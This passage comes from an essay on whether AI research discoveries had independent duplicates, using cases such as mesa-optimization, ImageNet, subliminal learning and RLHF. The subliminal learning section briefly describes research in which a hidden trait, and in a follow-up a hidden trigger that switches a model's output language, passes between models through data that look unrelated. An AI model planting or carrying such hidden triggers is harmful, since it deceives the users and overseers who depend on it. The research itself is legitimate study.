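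The broad worry that training could produce a system with goals of its own was not new. Eliezer Yudkowsky had written about "optimization daemons", a term Hubinger and colleagues found misleading and hoped to replace. Paul Christiano had asked in 2018 whether the smallest circuit for a task could contain such a daemon. In November of that year, Jan Leike and colleagues described the "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward a system trains on and the one its behaviour seems to pursue. Hubinger and colleagues present their own problem as a kind of reward-result gap. Their narrower contribution was to define mesa-optimization and divide alignment into inner and outer parts, and the closest precedent for that, the reward-result gap, came only seven months earlier.

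Nobody is known to have duplicated the concepts in "Risks from Learned Optimization" that made it seem worrying for a network to learn its own reinforcement learning procedure. The experiments that the paper describes as closest to producing mesa-optimizers do look like a duplicate, since two groups posted papers in November 2016 on networks that had apparently learned such a procedure.

The lack of a known duplicate is especially weak evidence that nobody else had the idea when the contribution is a conceptual framing. There is no equation to match, so a similar analysis in other words could go unnoticed or be taken for a separate idea. Once a framing succeeds, people also describe their later ideas in its vocabulary, so they don't need a rival one. The people most likely to develop a rival were already involved in this paper. Christiano and Leike both gave feedback on drafts, so the paper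 could have begun to pre-empt rivals before publication. Scott Garrabrant co-wrote both this paper and *Logical Induction*, and MIRI supported both, which gives some idea of how few people were asking such questions.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs labeled with the objects in them. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), it had over 3 million images in more than 5,000 categories in 2009, when researchers commonly used sets such as LabelMe, with 37,000 images, and PASCAL VOC, with 30,000. It grew to over 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Its creators took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. They hired people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website to label the images, as *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes.

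The closest earlier dataset to ImageNet was probably 80 Million Tiny Images, from 2008. It also used nouns from WordNet and was much larger, but its images were only 32 pixels wide and its labels came from search engines without people checking them. ImageNet's specific contribution was therefore a very large public set of ordinary photographs with labels that people had verified. Mechanical Turk, the cheapest way to get people to verify labels, had opened only about four years earlier, in 2005, so ImageNet wasn't decades ahead of other work.

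Building ImageNet still required someone to think it was worth the effort. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), the project grew out of the belief that a lack of large real-world datasets was a central problem for AI. If three people each looked at all 14 million images for two seconds per image, the work would take about 23,000 hours in total, or nearly 12 years for one full-time employee, not counting rejected images.

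After the release, a second team would have paid that cost for something it could download. A duplicate would also have been less useful than the original, because researchers need a shared test to compare their methods. The creators ran a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues counted more than fifty institutions that had taken part by then. A deep neural network won the 2012 competition by a wide margin, which persuaded many people to take such networks seriously. An independently built duplicate would have had no such history. The lack of one therefore doesn't show whether another group would have built something similar around 2012.

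### Subliminal learning

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical set-up. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal.

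The effect is most reliable when both models come from the same original. A toy calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, and acquiring a trait changes the teacher's weights by (2, 1). On an unrelated input of (1, 1), the teacher's output is 3 higher than the student's. One training step of size 0.1 moves the student's weights by 0.1 · 3 · (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3). If the input (1, 0) stands for the question about animals, the student's answer to it also rises by 0.3, towards the teacher's, even though that question was never in the training data. This argument doesn't apply to models with different histories, because the same weights may have different functions in each.

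*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern in real models. A student trained on numbers from a teacher steered with a single "cat" vector mentioned cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. Removing that vector's direction from the training data prevented the effect.

The closest match to Cloud's paper appeared a month earlier. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small network on random points with random labels from three classes, so that it could only memorise them. They then trained a second network on 60% of the points, using the first network's *soft labels* (its probabilities for all three classes). On the held-out 40%, the second network was right about 50% of the time. A network trained on the original labels alone was right about 30% of the time, no better than guessing. In some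 larger experiments, accuracy with soft labels reached 100%.

Both teams found that a student can learn things about its teacher that its training examples don't openly contain, and *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites both papers. Their narrower findings differ. Cloud's team transferred a preference through ordinary, unrelated text. The other team used soft labels, which carry far more detail than a list of numbers, sometimes enough to reconstruct the teacher's whole function, and the hidden knowledge concerned more data points of the same kind. Both findings have a precursor in knowledge distillation, the practice of training one network on another's outputs, which dates from 2014 and 2015.

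Later work is little evidence of how long others would have taken to find the narrow result, because the paper attracted attention at once. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred a hidden trigger that makes a model answer in French when a prompt contains a woman's name. Sztyber-Betley and two of her three co-authors had worked on the original paper, so theirs is a continuation. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* narrows the claim by attributing the effect to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) widens it, reporting that transfer between different models is possible when the teacher's questions cover a broad range of subjects. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the original experiments as finding no such transfer.

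The period before the paper is more informative. The experiment was cheap and already possible, since LoRA dates from 2021 and researchers had trained language models on other models' text for years. But there was no obvious reason to ask a model about its favourite animal after training it on numbers.

### Reasons for a missing twin

The table gives the likeliest explanation for each case. The third column measures how long the main ingredients were available before somebody combined them.

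| Contribution | Closest earlier work | Time available | Why no twin is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction, 2016 | Weakened betting arguments, 1967; a learning market, 2012 | A few years to several decades | Few people working on the question |
| Singular learning theory, 2001 | Hironaka's theorem, 1964 | 37 years | Little demand; few people with the mathematics |
| Mesa-optimization, 2019 | Optimization daemons; the reward-result gap, 2018 | Months to a few years | A small community that shared drafts and then a vocabulary |
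| ImageNet, 2009 | 80 Million Tiny Images, 2008 | About four years | High cost, then free release |
| Subliminal learning, 2025 | Leakage through soft labels, June 2025 | Several years | Surprise |

Free release also helps explain why the Transformer has no known duplicate, since anyone could use the published design, but other people may still have had the idea. A lack of interested people, by contrast, suggests that no one else was about to succeed at the time, though a field can fill up quickly once it becomes fashionable. Singular learning theory would probably have had more potential rivals if neural networks had mattered as much in 2001 as they did twenty years later.

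Surprise is the hardest reason to assess, because a finding can look obvious once people have an explanation for it. Making surprising discoveries may not be pure luck. Several of the researchers who discovered subliminal learning had also discovered emergent misalignment a few months earlier, perhaps because they were willing to run odd experiments that other groups wouldn't have thought worth trying.

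## What does a duplicate show about how soon others would have succeeded?

If a second team publishes the same result three weeks later, the first team seems to have made little difference. The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who started the forum thread on highly counterfactual discoveries, argues that finding a result first probably didn't change much if somebody else would have found it shortly afterwards. He concludes that researchers who want to have an effect should learn from discoveries that nobody else was close to making. A forum commenter applied similar logic to the two 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders and concluded that no single team was critical, so slowing the research down would require stopping every team.

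When two papers match closely, it is reasonable to infer that the result would have appeared soon even without one of them. If the rectified flow group had never existed, the flow-matching formula would still have been public 23 days later. But one duplicated result doesn't show that others would soon have produced the whole line of research, nor does the lack of a duplicate mean that a result would otherwise have taken years.

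### What a few weeks are worth

One participant in Wentworth's thread pointed out that if each important discovery depends on the one before, making one a year early brings every later one forward by a year too. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) makes a similar argument about AI, warning that a small early push can have large effects later because progress often looks exponential for a long stretch.

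Exponential growth alone doesn't lengthen a head start, though. If capability doubles every year, a one-month head start keeps it about 6% higher than it would have been. The gap grows in absolute terms, but each later milestone still arrives only one month sooner. The head start lengthens only if the early result brings the field money or people it wouldn't otherwise have had.

A head start can also shrink. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training language models on people's judgements. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023, he guessed that if AI development slowed by a year, researchers would later win back half to two-thirds of the lost time by picking up easy improvements faster. By the same reasoning, a month's head start might shrink to 10 to 15 days. Conjecture argues more convincingly that if every researcher excuses a small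 acceleration because it is small, the accelerations add up. Fifty steps in a row, each a week early, would bring progress forward by almost a year.

The second team's work is also valuable because it can serve as a replication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied 1,611 races to publish the structure of a protein, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps each new structure hidden until its release. The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the pair's total, so other scientists still made use of them. In one race, teams in Irvine and Leiden found essentially the same structure, but the Leiden team did more than repeat a measurement because it combined crystallography with a second technique, nuclear magnetic resonance. In 2018, the editors of *PLoS Biology* compared "scooped" papers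 to the second ascent of Everest and announced that they would consider them for publication.

Two versions of a result can also contribute different things. Without Meta's researchers, for example, the hobbyist's formula for handling longer texts would still have appeared when it did, but the mathematical argument for it might have come later.

### A simple model of pre-emption

Suppose one rival is working on the same result when the first team posts its paper. Assume the rival has the same chance of finishing each week, however long it has already worked. Its remaining time then follows an exponential distribution with some mean τ, and the chance that it has still not finished after a time *t* is exp(−*t*/τ).

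Now suppose that the rival stops at a time *w* after the first posting, because by then it has seen the paper. A duplicate appears only if the rival finishes before *w*, so

P(duplicate) = 1 − exp(−*w*/τ)

The table uses a *w* of one month. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *w* or τ for machine learning.

| Mean wait without pre-emption (τ) | Chance that a duplicate appears | Average lag of the duplicates that appear |
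|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 28% | 14 days |
| 12 months | 8% | 15 days |
| 10 years | 0.8% | 15 days |

Even when the rival would have needed only three more months on average, no duplicate appears 72% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking that three months and ten years are equally likely should raise the probability of ten years only from 50% to 58% after seeing no duplicate, but should raise the probability of three months to 97% after seeing one.

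With several rivals, τ is the mean time until the first of them succeeds. If four independent rivals each need 12 months on average, τ is three months, so crowded fields should produce more duplicates even if no single team is quick.

The results depend heavily on *w*, and one month may be too short. Hill and Stein found no loss of citations for protein structures released within a month of the winner, but a loss of about half after eight months, so the reason to carry on fades gradually. Machine learning conferences that treat recent papers as concurrent also give slower teams some time. If *w* is three months, the chance of a duplicate rises to 63% for a τ of three months and 22% for a τ of 12 months, so a missing duplicate is stronger evidence that τ is long. For a result that nobody reads, *w* can be decades. Neglect is a useful test of singletons because, if τ were five years, the chance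 that nobody repeated a result in 20 years of neglect would be under 2%, provided people were still looking for it.

Real rivals often continue after being beaten. In the protein races, about 85% of the beaten projects still reached publication, but those teams had already finished their structures. Teams that had collected their data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival published took 1.4 years longer to deposit one. They tended to add more structures and write more about what the protein does, so a project that would have produced a duplicate produced a different paper.

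### Why short lags mislead

The last column of the table barely changes. The average lag among the duplicates that appear is

τ − *w* / (exp(*w*/τ) − 1)

which is close to half of *w* whenever τ is much longer than *w*. Slow rivals drop out before they can publish, so only the fast ones leave a lag to measure. A list of duplicates with lags of two weeks is therefore what one would expect in a field where rivals usually need three months, and also in one where they usually need ten years. What differs is how often duplicates appear, and nobody has a reliable rate for machine learning.

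For a particular pair, the lag measures the time between publications, and comparing earlier dates can shrink the gap or reverse the order. In the Irvine and Leiden race, Irvine's structures became public nine weeks before Leiden's. Irvine had deposited them in the archive only one week before Leiden, and Leiden had collected its data seven months before Irvine.

The error is larger when both teams depend on the same earlier work, as the two sparse autoencoder teams of 2023 did. If another group would have needed two years to produce an equivalent of that work, both papers might have been delayed by up to two years and could still have appeared 19 days apart.

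### The near-duplicate of RLHF

RLHF gives these questions some practical importance, because it helped to produce ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. An early version for language models came from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an OpenAI paper that Christiano co-wrote. They showed people four possible outputs for the same text and asked them to pick the best. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each output *i* a score *r*ᵢ that predicted the choice:

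P(people choose *b*) = exp(*r*_b) / Σᵢ exp(*r*ᵢ)

For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first output has a 61% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to maximise

*R* = *r* − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability the model now gives to its output and ρ is the probability it gave before this training. The second term stops the model from drifting into nonsense that happens to score well. If training makes an output four times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.14. With only 5,000 human choices, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time.

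In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, from the same month, September 2019, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained programs to summarise news articles using a reward learned from human ratings. They worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt in Germany and Bar-Ilan University in Israel, and their problem came from research on summaries. Developers were training these programs to maximise ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary, but more than half of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE were not good by human judgement. People rated the summaries produced with the new reward significantly higher than those of the best existing systems.

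Their more successful formula for learning the reward compares two summaries at a time. With two options instead of four, OpenAI's formula is the same, so for scores of 2 and 1, both predict that the higher-scoring option wins 73% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues describe the other paper as concurrent, and a few weeks would have been too little time to build either project from the other's preprint. Both teams cite a 2018 paper by Julia Kreutzer and colleagues on learning to translate from human ratings, so they shared at least one precursor.

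OpenAI's project was more ambitious than Böhm and colleagues'. Böhm's group had ratings for 2,500 summaries and did not adjust the language model inside their reward network. OpenAI's team fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, both to score outputs and to write them, and tried several tasks with up to 60,000 human choices. The near-duplicate is good evidence that somebody would have trained a summariser on learned human judgements by late 2019 without OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that Böhm's group would have gone on to train a general chatbot.

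### How much difference did RLHF's developers make?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano defended his work on RLHF against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, and that training on good examples worked nearly as well. He added that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that somebody would develop it. In a footnote he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

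A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought this was far too low. He believed ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and he credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. Their views moved closer during the exchange, with Christiano finally estimating that AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if ChatGPT had not been released, and the critic estimating about 8 to 16 weeks.

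They also disagreed about who would have done the work without Christiano. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have done this or something equally good. The critic answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would remove a commercial bottleneck. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that had not got the idea from Christiano, which in effect meant an independent duplicate. Anthropic had an RLHF team, but he discounted it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The Darmstadt paper partly meets his demand, though it did not come from a team building a commercial assistant.

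If ordinary training on good conversations could have produced a similar chatbot, the world could have had something like ChatGPT on time without anyone else discovering RLHF. One piece of evidence is the difference between two OpenAI models. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that people had rated highly and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference real but modest. One user found ChatGPT much better at dialogue than text-davinci-002, but others noted that the models might also have differed in their underlying data. The critic pointed to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. It remains unclear how good the substitute would have been, and Christiano's estimate of a few days depends on that.

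Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, developing it early must have done neither good nor harm. Christiano disagreed: "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." Conjecture doubted the premise, warning researchers not to assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step, which Conjecture says took a few years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game.

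### Can discoverers judge what was inevitable?

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano said he "pretty much" thought RLHF would happen at some point, so his own part was mostly to speed it up. Bahdanau was similarly modest about attention. Such statements call for caution because researchers may be understating their role out of modesty or to feel less responsible. A researcher who fears that a discovery did harm has a motive to believe it was coming anyway, though wanting a prize would be a motive to believe the opposite. Christiano doesn't use inevitability as a complete excuse, since he said in the same interview that speeding up AI was bad on balance.

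His own recollections also complicate the claim. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. A method that most experts dismiss can still be close to discovery, but not because it is obvious to everyone. He had also planned to finish a language-model version in the first half of 2018, but his team finished it in 2019. If someone running a project can misjudge its schedule by that much, estimates of when unknown rivals would have finished should have wide margins of error.

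Such beliefs can rarely be checked against records, but the protein researchers' can. Hill and Stein asked 822 of them how likely a rival was to beat them to publication after they had submitted a paper. The average answer was 27%, but the rate in the archive was about 3%. If that period lasts about four months, the pre-emption model gives a mean wait of 13 months using the researchers' answer and 11 years using the archive's rate. Eleven years is too long for a contested protein, because the archive's rate also covers many proteins that nobody else was studying. Still, the researchers clearly thought their rivals were closer than they were. Their estimates were about the future, but discoverers who make the same mistake in hindsight will overestimate how soon others would have succeeded.

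A judgement about how soon others would have succeeded is easier to trust if it lists the rivals and what each of them had. Albert Einstein called special relativity "ripe for discovery in 1905" because Hendrik Lorentz already had the key equations and Henri Poincaré had taken them further. Gunnar Nordström and David Hilbert came closest to general relativity, but they were following Einstein's own work and arguably would not have been close without him.
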